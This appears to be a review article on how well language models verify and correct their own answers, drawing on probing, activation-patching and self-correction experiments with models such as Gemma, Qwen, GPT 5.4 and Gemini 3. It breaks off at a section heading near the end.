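A model sometimes still generates the old answer after being trained on a new one. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) tested Qwen-3-4B on reworded questions after a single update. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, the model gave the outdated answer 9.8% of the time on one set of facts. A method designed to suppress old answers cut this to 1.3%.

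### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Outside researchers cannot control what GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 learned from, so Davidson and colleagues used three kinds of record that receive different amounts of press coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. The records ran from 2002 to 2024, while the web grew enormously. To make false statements, the researchers changed index values by up to 2%, basketball scores by one to ten points, and two of the five main lottery numbers.

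The results followed the same order as in the training experiment. The models could neither generate nor verify the oldest and least covered facts. They could verify facts with somewhat more coverage but often not generate them, and could do both for the best covered facts. Index values reached this last stage earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it. Year and subject are only rough stand-ins for exposure, but other evidence also links recall to exposure. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Recall rose along an S-shaped curve with a combination of model size and the topic's frequency in training text, and these two factors explained 60% of the variation among 16 of the models.

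Basketball games from around 2013 fall in the middle stage. GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time when asked for it, but accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about a score and that Alice is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 for the score, it backs Alice half the time. If they ask it to verify each of their scores, there are four possible outcomes:

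| | Rejects Bob's false score (88%) | Accepts Bob's false score (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts Alice's true score (80%)** | 70.4%: Alice wins | 9.6%: both accepted |
| **Rejects Alice's true score (20%)** | 17.6%: neither accepted | 2.4%: Bob wins |

When the model agrees with only one of them, it agrees with Alice about 97% of the time (70.4 out of 72.8). This calculation multiplies the two rates as if the verdicts were independent. They probably aren't, since GPT 5.4 is likely to make errors on both questions if it has rarely encountered the game.

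A model's own errors are likely to be harder for it to reject than these scores, which the researchers altered at random. If the same rates applied to self-correction, GPT 5.4 would reject 44 of 50 wrong answers and 10 of 50 right ones.

Asking a second company's model is not an independent check either. On index values, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rejected the same true statements more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated, and accepted the same false statements more than three times as often.

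The researchers looked for the multi-verse state in weekly positions on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American song chart. They asked models whether a song had held a certain position in a given week. Models were worse at rejecting a false song if it had held that position in a nearby week than if it was picked at random from the top ten. The effect was largest for songs one week away and faded by five weeks. This is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because a chart for a past week never goes out of date. The models may just have confused neighbouring weeks, which would also explain why Gemini 3 Flash made the error about equally often with earlier and later weeks. GPT 5.4, however, made it more often with earlier weeks.

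### More reasoning and smaller models

Both companies let users set how much a model reasons before it answers. Raising this setting from "low" to "medium" barely changed generation accuracy in any model. GPT 5.4 stayed at 45% correct across the three kinds of record. It accepted more true statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61%, down from 64%). GPT 5.4 mini shifted much more, accepting 91% of true statements (up from 71%) and rejecting 43% of false ones (down from 54%). Most of the apparent improvement in verification came from accepting more statements, whether true or false. The two larger Gemini models changed little.

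Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that reasoning helped recall considerably. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. With reasoning turned on, the models built for it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not reliably recall without it. The two results are compatible because this one compares no reasoning with some, and the other compares some with more. A lottery draw also has few related facts that could help a model recall it.

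The smaller commercial models are products of distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs. At low reasoning effort, Davidson and colleagues obtained these averages over the three kinds of record:

| Model | Generates the right answer | Accepts true statements | Rejects false statements | Verification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% |
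| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% |

The gap between verification and generation accuracy grows from 28 to 39 points in the GPT family and from 18 to 31 in the Gemini family. The GPT figure is misleading because nano scores only 39% on verification, below the 50% expected from guessing, and its gap is large only because it generates nothing correct. The increase in Gemini is more meaningful because Flash Lite still verifies above chance. Distillation may not be the only cause of that increase, though, since Flash Lite is also smaller and stores its weights at lower precision.

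GPT 5.4 nano often declined to give lottery numbers, which was sensible because it got none right, but no model ever declined to verify a proposed answer. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had no way to look up a draw from 2002, it accepted the proposed numbers on the grounds that statements in such prompts are usually accurate, and a verdict reached this way gives no information about the lottery.

### Why an earlier study found no gap

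Song and colleagues measured a near-zero gap between generation and verification on factual questions in Qwen-2 models, which seems to contradict these results. They took their questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real searches. Davidson and colleagues suggest that these facts appeared often enough in the models' training data for generation to catch up with verification.

That can only be part of the answer, because even the largest Qwen-2 model missed more than half of the questions, so most of the facts had clearly not reached the final stage. Exposure could still reconcile the two studies if most of the missed facts had rarely appeared in the models' training data. Suppose that, of every 100 facts, 40 appeared often, 50 hardly ever and 10 a moderate number of times. Even a wide gap between recognition and recall on those 10 would hardly change the overall average.

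How the gap is measured probably matters too. Song and colleagues measured how well each model selected among its own answers, so a fact that it could recognise but never wrote added nothing to the gap. The experiment with invented facts found the widest gaps when models could recognise facts but never wrote them. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that this also happens with real questions. For 9% of them, a score computed from a model's internal state ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

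### Facts learned in pretraining

The invented facts were simple links between two names, which a model can recall in a single step. The models learned them by fine-tuning on short, explicit sentences after pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Fine-tuning may not be a good guide to pretraining. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models acquire new facts slowly through fine-tuning and quickly get worse at facts they learned earlier.

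In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested each of 230 real facts in six formats on 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, most of them from pretraining. They recorded when the model could first handle at least a quarter of the facts in each format. The order was the reverse of that in the fine-tuning experiment. Sentence completion and filling in a blank came first, after 70,000 training steps, followed by open questions at 85,000 and multiple choice at 99,000. True/false judgments came only in the last stage of pretraining.

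The likely reason is that OLMo had to learn how to answer a true/false question, whereas Davidson and colleagues started with models that already could. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated learning facts from learning to answer prompts about them. They taught two copies of a small model the same invented capitals in the same sentences, such as "The capital of X is Y." One copy had earlier seen other capitals in five different forms, while the other had seen them only as statements. Both could complete the familiar sentence almost perfectly. Given the unfamiliar prompt "- Capital of X:", the first copy supplied 97.7% of the capitals and the second none. Earlier practice with wrong capitals still raised the score on this prompt from zero to 64%.

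For individual facts, the OLMo results do fit the idea that recognition requires less than recall. Elhelo and colleagues took facts the model had first learned in one format and measured how often it could also handle them in a second format by the time it had mastered that format. It could do so for 40–90% of facts when the first format required producing the answer, but for only 3–42% when the first format required choosing it. These figures exclude cases where the second format was true/false questions.

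Calderon and colleagues found the same difference in finished models, using facts from Wikipedia. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question ran in the same direction as the original text, and 74% when the question was reversed, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. In multiple choice, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Recall was also worse for rarer facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages, nearly as many as from the most visited. Without reasoning, however, it could recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most visited.

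## Measurements inside the model: signs that the answer just given is wrong

Under greedy decoding, a model builds its answer from the tokens it rates most probable. Yet when asked whether that answer is right, the same model sometimes replies that it is wrong. Choosing the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable complete answer, as in the earlier example of answers beginning with "X" and "Y". But that explains little in the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, because a typical answer was only one to three tokens long. They looked inside the model for a judgment of the answer that is at least partly separate from the process that produced it.

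### Two kinds of confidence

Similarly, people often notice their own mistakes without any feedback (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012, *Metacognition in human decision-making*). *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares several mathematical models of how this could work.

Suppose a person has to say whether a pattern is moving left or right. The brain gets a noisy reading of the motion, and the person answers "right" if the reading is above zero and "left" if it is below. In a *first-order* model, confidence comes from that same reading. If the true value is +1 for right and −1 for left, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 0.2 leads to the answer "right", with a 60% chance of being correct. Readings closer to zero give lower confidence. But because the person always gives the more likely answer, confidence never falls below 50%, so the person can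 be unsure but can never conclude that they have made a mistake.

In a *second-order* model, confidence comes from another reading that is partly separate from the first. If this second reading is −1.5 and its noise is independent, it alone puts the chance of rightward motion at about 5%. But the person also knows that they answered "right", and answers based on readings this noisy are correct 84% of the time. Combining the two gives 21% confidence in the answer, so the person believes it was wrong. The more noise the two readings share, the fewer errors the person can catch.

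Fleming and Daw also describe a *postdecisional* model, in which confidence depends on the original reading plus evidence that arrives after the choice. This model can detect errors too, so noticing a mistake rules out the simplest first-order model but doesn't prove that there is a separate evaluation.

Kumaran and colleagues treat a language model's token probabilities as the first-order signal and argue that a system with only this signal could not detect its own errors. Strictly, this is true only when there are two possible answers. On an open question, the most probable answer may have a probability of only 10%, so a model could reasonably classify it as wrong from that number alone. A better test is whether token probabilities predict which answers the model rejects.

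### Gemma's verdicts on its own answers

In the trivia experiment, Gemma 3 27B gave its first answers without reasoning, each with one of ten confidence labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It was then prompted to judge each answer, Y or N, and prompted a third time for the correct answer.

Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It rejected 540 wrong answers and then changed 528 of them. It also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just accepted, perhaps because the third prompt left it room to reason. Only about a third of the 856 wrong answers it changed became right, so it corrected roughly one in six of all its wrong answers. Accuracy still rose by 3.7 points, because Gemma changed very few right answers to wrong ones. The size of the gain depends on the grader, GPT-4o, which agreed with simple text matching on 93.2% of the first answers but on only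 83.8% of the wordier second ones.

The researchers compared signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of another. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Token probabilities and stated confidence separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones about equally well (0.76 and 0.74). But among the wrong answers, token probabilities barely predicted which ones Gemma would reject (0.53), while stated confidence predicted this considerably better (0.70). Gemma's verdicts must therefore depend on something besides token probabilities. Stated confidence has an advantage in this comparison, though, because it is a reply to a question about the answer's quality, as the verdict is.

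### A verdict that forms before the question

As a language model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called activations. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, each with 5,376 activations per token. A hidden-state probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some property from the activations. Earlier probes had found signs of whether an answer was correct. According to Kumaran and colleagues, Hadas Orgad and others showed in 2024 that these signs lie mainly in the tokens of the exact answer, and that a model can encode the right answer while consistently producing a wrong one.

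Kumaran and colleagues placed their own probe at the line break straight after the answer. A token's activations can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so by the line break Gemma has processed the question and the full answer but not the request to verify it. They recorded the activations while Gemma reread its answer in the second prompt, and tested each probe on questions left out of its training. These are the AUROCs at layer 30:

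| What the score has to predict | Cases | Token probability | Stated confidence | Outside signals combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on any answer | 7,223 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Verdict on a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Whether Gemma changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 856 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

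The combined column adds other information that an outsider could have, including whether the answer was right (first row) and how strongly Gemma favoured Y over N (last two rows). A classifier that used only the wording and length of the question and answer reached 0.56 on the verdicts, so the probe was not relying only on surface features of the text.

The 0.99 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not how well it detects errors, and Gemma's verdict was favourable for 68% of its errors. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma later favoured Y over N, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The result shows that Gemma's verdict is almost fully determined before anyone asks for it.

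The bottom row shows how well the probe predicts repair. Given one changed answer that became right and one that did not, it ranks them correctly 61% of the time. None of the outside signals did much better than guessing, so the probe does add information, but 61% is a poor basis for deciding which answers to revise. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the signal encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error, which is a strong claim to base on such a small effect. The probe did better on another task, in which Gemma labelled the logical relation between two sentences, ranking 86% of pairs correctly. However, probes trained to predict repair on one task were close to guessing on the other (55% and 48%), so there is no sign of a general marker for repairable errors.

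### Changing the activations

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers test whether the model uses it by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma's activations that separates high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. Shifting the line break's activations along this direction raised or lowered the confidence that Gemma later stated. The same shift had no effect at the token from which Gemma produces the first word of its answer. When they transplanted the line break's activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same.

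They then blocked some tokens from drawing on others. With a short prompt, cutting the final token off from the question and answer had no more effect than a control. Cutting it off from the line break changed the stated confidence in about 21% of cases, roughly twice the control rate. Gemma thus appears to evaluate an answer as soon as the answer is complete, and to retrieve that evaluation when prompted for it. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures of token probability together explained 10%.

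Kumaran and colleagues used a similar method, activation patching, to study error detection on 1,000 of the trivia questions. They first replaced the tokens of each answer with an average over other answers, which removed the information Gemma needed to check it. This lowered *d′* from 1.17 to 0.09. *d′* is zero when a model accepts right and wrong answers equally often and grows as the two rates move apart. They then restored the original activations at one token in one layer. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised *d′* to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the drop. Restoring the next token had no effect, even though a probe could also predict the verdict from that token.

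The line break is therefore sufficient to recover most of Gemma's error detection, but it is not necessary. When the researchers left the answer intact and replaced only the line break's activations with an average, a procedure called mean ablation, *d′* hardly changed at any layer. Ablating the last token of the answer at layer 27 lowered *d′* from 1.20 to 0.82, and ablating both tokens lowered it to 0.31. The two tokens probably carry much the same signal, so Gemma can detect errors without the line break as long as the last answer token is intact. At earlier layers, ablating the last answer token alone wiped out error detection. But that token also carries part of the answer, so ablating it could have removed either Gemma's evaluation or part of the answer being evaluated.

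The main results held for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 3,500 questions. It accepted 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%. A probe at the line break predicted its verdicts with an AUROC of 0.96, and predicted which of the wrong answers it changed would become correct with an AUROC of 0.68. Restoring the line break again recovered most of the lost error detection, and ablating it alone again had little effect. One difference was that scrambling the answer lowered Qwen's *d′* only from 1.44 to 0.83. The researchers suggest that the question alone still indicated its difficulty. Some apparent error detection may therefore be recognition of hard questions.

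### Wrong answers that Gemma had not written

Kumaran and colleagues also planted wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions. GPT-4o wrote three for each: one plausible, one on the right topic but clearly wrong, and one from an unrelated field. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. It accepted 59% of its own errors on the same questions.

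The paper gives two explanations for why Gemma might seem to favour its own work. At one point it describes a bias specific to self-generated answers, and elsewhere it attributes the pattern to how difficult each answer is to evaluate. The experiment cannot distinguish between them. The prompt introduced the planted answers as "The candidate's answer" instead of "Your answer", so the text and the stated author changed together. The two sets of errors also fell on different questions. Gemma's own errors were all on questions it had got wrong, whereas the planted ones covered the whole set, most of which Gemma could answer.

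When Gemma replaced a planted answer, the new answer was right 83–89% of the time, compared with about a third of the time when it replaced its own errors. The mix of questions probably also explains this difference. The probe predicted successful repairs better for planted answers too, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, but it may largely have been separating the questions Gemma could already answer from those it could not.

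### Standing by an answer and being right

If the signal after the answer predicts Gemma's verdict much better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, it may reflect a readiness to stand by the answer more than an estimate of its correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. The model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions, then decided in a later prompt whether to show each answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". One probe used the activations just after the answer, before any mention of this decision, and predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94. Another probe used the same activations to predict whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only 0.66.

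This difference could arise even if confidence were only a noisy estimate of the chance of being right. If the model withheld every answer whose confidence was below some threshold, confidence would predict the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran tested this explanation in four models that answer without written reasoning, by removing from their stated confidence whatever token probabilities could account for. Under this explanation, the remainder should have been noise. It still predicted the decision to show or withhold the answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64 across eight combinations of model and question set, but not correctness (0.49). The argument depends on token probabilities capturing most of what the model has computed about correctness. They were the best available measure of it in these models.

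The two properties are still related, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. But a model that revises only the answers it is not ready to commit to will leave its confident errors uncorrected. This fits the trivia experiment, in which Gemma 3 stated much higher confidence in the wrong answers it accepted than in the ones it rejected.

### Sums that small models compute but do not check

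In arithmetic, a check can also fail because it does not use the right result, even though the model has computed it. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, could label short worked problems as valid or invalid. Some contained a planted error, such as a solution stating that 5 + 8 = 16 and then concluding that Jane has 13 apples. A model got credit for a pair only if it labelled the faulty solution invalid and a matching correct one valid. Qwen-2.5-1.5B did this for about 60% of pairs, and the other models for 86–99%.

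The researchers then repeated the error, so that the sum and the conclusion both gave 16. All four models now had great difficulty, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12% of pairs correctly, because it usually labelled the faulty solution valid. Yet all four got every sum right when they had to complete the equation themselves.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the failure to what they call consistency heads, components in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits in the two places without recomputing the sum. A probe could read the correct sum from the activations only in higher layers, after this comparison. Copying activations from layer 22 back into layer 1 improved accuracy on the repeated errors by around 81%, which in their view effectively closed the gap. In ordinary use, a result from a high layer can return to the lowest layers only if the model writes it as a token. That may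 be one reason writing out the steps helps models check answers.

These errors came from templates, and the sums involved only single digits. So the study shows how a check can miss a result the model has computed, but not how often larger models miss their own mistakes this way.

### What a probe can show

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. A probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones will use any feature that differs between them in the training questions, and that feature may have little to do with truth on other questions. Tran (2026) notes in *Not One Belief* that the probes Orgad and others trained in 2024 generalised poorly from one set of questions to another.

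Tran tested whether such a probe still tracks truth once a conversation continues. He trained it to predict whether a model's first answer was right, froze it, and applied it again after a follow-up message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average score rose when the model repeated a wrong answer or switched to a right answer that the user had supplied, and fell when the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, not whether that answer is true. The rise after repeated errors does suggest that the probe isn't measuring truth alone, but persistence alone doesn't seem to explain the results either, because the score also rose when the model switched to a right answer.

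When Tran scored questions left out of the probe's training, repeated errors raised the score in Qwen2.5-7B (by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1) and Llama-3-8B (by 0.20), but the rise did not hold up in four other models. On the questions the probe had trained on, repeated errors raised the score in all 24 combinations of model and question set. That result is weaker evidence because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training examples perfectly, which pushes the scores of wrong first answers close to zero and leaves them little room to move except up. Tran did not alter any activations, so the experiment cannot show whether the signal influences what the model does.

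Even so, a probe that works well on first answers may not keep working. Tran's probe separated Qwen2.5-7B's right and wrong first answers with an AUROC of 0.85 on questions left out of training, but this fell to 0.65 after a single message arguing for a wrong answer.

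## Behavioural experiments: asking a model to review its answer unaided

A signal inside a model is useful in practice only if the model acts on it when revising. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by asking models to review their own answers and counting what changed. The early results conflicted, largely because of how researchers set up their comparisons.

### Early gains and the objections to them

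In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, write feedback on it, and rewrite the answer using the feedback, up to four times. They gave the model a few worked examples of each step. Across GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, which ranged from speeding up code to thinking up acronyms.

Some of these gains look larger than they are. The largest was for GPT-4 in dialogue, where the score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. These figures are the shares of comparisons that the first and refined replies won when a judge chose between them. If refinement had made no difference, each would have won 50%, so the refined reply scored 24.6 percentage points above that baseline.

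On school mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, the method raised scores by at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its answers, although about a quarter of them were wrong. When an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong, scores rose by more than five points.

Huang and colleagues also found that successful correction depended on outside help, and that reviewing without it lowered the score. GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 arithmetic word problems correctly, but it had only 183 right after one unaided review and 178 after a second. When the program consulted the answer key and stopped reviewing as soon as an answer was right, GPT-4 finished with 195. It could therefore correct four of its nine errors within two rounds, but it could not identify the nine wrong answers unaided. If it also corrected about four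 errors in the first unaided review, it must have changed about twelve right answers to wrong ones in the same round.

Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review request on each model. None improved accuracy, but the size of the loss depended on the wording. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62% to 43.5% after one review when instructed to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", and to 58% when instructed only to verify the answer and explain. GPT-4-Turbo lost between 0.5 and 3.5 points.

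Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the published successes and found that many rested on unfair comparisons. In some, the program had access to the right answers. The RCI method used them to leave correct responses alone, which hid any damage that a review would have done. In one test, Reflexion based its feedback on a comparison between the model's answer and the correct one. Other experiments used a weak first prompt. In one, the model removed harmful content that the first prompt had not told it to avoid. For some tasks in *Self-Refine*, the first prompt contained unsuitable instructions or examples with wrong labels, while the review prompts were sound.

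Kamoi and colleagues proposed that a fair test must start from the model's best effort, made with every resource that the review will have. By that standard, they found no study up to May 2024 in which prompting alone had enabled a model to improve its answers on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose answers split into parts that are easy to check one by one. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can then check each one's birthplace separately. They also concluded that models were fairly good at repairing an answer once they had reliable feedback, but weak at producing that feedback.

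*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* disputes the theory behind the early optimism. It argues that the argument from computational complexity should be irrelevant to language models to the extent that they do "approximate retrieval". If a model produces both its solution and its check by recalling similar text, it makes no difference that the check needs fewer logical steps. Satisfiability problems are a good test of this view because the theoretical advantage of checking is about as large for them as for any problem.

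### Formulas, exam questions and word games

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five newer models 234 formulas, each with at least one solution. Each model proposed a truth value for every variable. In a second prompt, they told it to act as a strict verifier, check the brackets one at a time, and correct the proposal if any failed. All the models ran at temperature zero. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported counts.

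| Model | Right at first | Right after review | Errors repaired (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 58% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

No model turned more than 2.1% of all the formulas from correct to incorrect. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the retrieval argument, because a model that could only recall similar text would have little basis for correcting at least half of the wrong formulas while leaving almost every correct one alone. Gemini 3 Pro's perfect correction rate is based on only seven errors, but it also kept all 227 of its correct answers correct.

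Results are more mixed on tasks without such a simple check. Stav and colleagues tested five models on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. Each model answered, wrote a critique, and then answered again with the critique in view. All five improved on the open-ended questions, by between 1.4 and 11.7 points. On the multiple-choice questions, three improved and two got slightly worse. Claude Haiku changed its answer from wrong to right on 12.75% of all the multiple-choice questions and from right to wrong on 13.25%.

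The researchers also used 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Every model's score rose on these too, though only two of the increases were statistically significant. But four of the five models changed more than half of their initially right answers to wrong ones. DeepSeek V3.1 first got 27 questions right. On review, it changed 17 of those to wrong answers and corrected 30 of its 173 wrong ones, so it ended with 40 right.

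Random changes could have produced most of that gain. DeepSeek changed 63% of its right answers. If each question had five options and DeepSeek had changed the same share of its wrong answers, picking a new option at random each time, it would have corrected about 27 errors. It actually corrected 30. A model that starts below chance can improve by changing its answers at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stood in for Gemini 3 Pro on this exam, does show signs of knowledge. It started at 34% and changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. Under the same assumptions, random changes at that rate would have corrected about 7% of its errors, but it corrected 16%.

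To find out how tasks where review helps differ from those where it doesn't, Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate how easy it is to check answers to each of the 23 reasoning tasks. These ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from review, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Ratings of how much reasoning a task needs had a correlation of 0.54 with the gain. Film recommendation, which was rated low on both, lost 4.3 points on average, while a task about keeping track of who lies and who tells the truth gained 13.4.

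The correlation supports the idea that checkability matters, but there are plenty of exceptions. The bracket-matching task, which the raters judged easiest to check, gained only 3.1 points. Logic-grid puzzles gained the most, 16.2 points, despite a checkability rating well below the middle of the scale. Averaging over five models also raises the correlation by smoothing out noise; for single models it ranged from 0.13 to 0.68. The raters were themselves language models, so their ratings may partly reflect what language models happen to do well.

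Stav and colleagues also tested models on word games, where a move can be better or worse without being right or wrong. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words on the table and away from others. When Claude Haiku reviewed its clues, it replaced 98.7% of them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The researchers treat such a high rate of revision as a warning sign, but it can't fully explain the drop, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29. Revision helps only if the new clues are better than the old ones, and a model that replaces nearly all of its clues is hardly choosing between them.

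Small score differences in these games may mean nothing. In Wordle, where the player has six guesses to find a hidden word, Mistral Large changed almost none of its guesses on review, yet its score fell from 0.018 to 0.003.

### Would the gains survive a comparison at equal computation?

Answering and then reviewing takes at least twice as much computation as answering once, so a fair comparison would give the first attempt the same amount. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for a form of review in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read each other's answers and revise their own. A single attempt solved 76.7% of the GSM8K word problems. The three copies produced nine responses per problem and solved 83.0%. Taking the most common of nine separate answers, without any discussion, solved 88.2%.

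Stav and colleagues made no such comparison, and two details of their prompts suggest that one would have shrunk some of the gains. In the first prompt for the open-ended reasoning questions, they told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine" and return the exact string or number. In later prompts, they asked it to examine the logic and write out a new solution. Part of the improvement may therefore come from reasoning that the first prompt discouraged. Kamoi and colleagues warned about this kind of weak start. For the satisfiability problems, the first prompt included an instruction to analyse the formula, but only the review prompt included one to verify every bracket in turn.

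A rough calculation helps show what the review contributed there. If each model made two independent attempts at every formula and always recognised a correct one, Claude Haiku would solve 94% of the formulas, DeepSeek 95% and Gemini Flash Lite 85%. Their scores after review were 94%, 93% and 83%, so the review did about as well as one fresh attempt combined with nearly perfect recognition. Mistral scored 65% after review, compared with a calculated 57%, perhaps because it could start from a proposal that was almost right.

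Recognising the errors is the important part, because a fresh attempt without that recognition would have spoiled as many answers as it repaired. A majority vote would not be a good substitute, since a formula can have several solutions and two correct attempts need not agree. But a model could check every bracket before giving its first answer, if it had the room and the instruction to do so. Dip and colleagues found that a longer first attempt matched a separate check on hard mathematics problems, which suggests that much of the gain would then appear in the first answer. The model would still be able to check its work, but there would be less reason to ask it twice. Stav and colleagues suggest that Gemini 3 Pro's small gains on the reasoning tasks may mean it already corrects itself while working out its first answer.

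### Detecting an error and repairing it

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured separately how often models notice an error and how often they repair it. Three older models each attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, and Li kept only their wrong solutions. Li asked each model in one prompt whether its solution was correct, and in another to check each step and fix any errors. A third prompt repeated the repair task with a hint about where the error was, taken from the model's own attempt to locate it. Finally, Li allowed up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

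| Model | Right at first | Errors | Called wrong | Repaired | Repaired with hint | Repaired in up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 | 90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 | 114 |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired almost three times as many errors as it had flagged. The repair prompt had it redo the steps, and a model that recalculates a sum can get the right result without flagging the old one as wrong. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, flagging 82% of its wrong solutions but repairing only 27%.

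Li tested only incorrect solutions, so neither detection figure means much alone. A model that called everything wrong would score 100% on this test. GPT-3.5 may have been good at spotting errors, or it may have tended to call even correct work wrong, as it did with the yogurt calculation described earlier. The lack of correct solutions also makes the results of repeated rounds look better, because each round gives the model another chance to reach the right answer, and there are no initially right answers for it to change to wrong ones.

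Li gives most attention to what the paper calls the accuracy-correction paradox: the strongest model repaired the smallest share of its errors. DeepSeek-Chat repaired 16.7%, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired 5, so three more repairs would have put it level with GPT-3.5. Li gives a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35% for DeepSeek's rate, which includes the rates of both other models, so the experiment doesn't establish that the paradox exists.

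Li's explanation, the error depth hypothesis, is still plausible. Stronger models would make fewer arithmetic slips, and more of their remaining errors would come from misreading the problem, which is harder to notice on a second reading. As evidence, Li reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. But the models classified their own errors, and they may well be bad at this. The classification also seems to cover only a handful of cases, since it attributes 44% of DeepSeek's errors to misinterpretation, which matches 4 out of 9 but no whole number out of 30.

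In the paper's results, location hints cut repairs by roughly half for two of the three models but raised DeepSeek's from five to eight, so the paper is wrong to claim that hints hurt every model. A hint that points to the wrong step may keep a model from looking at the right one.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

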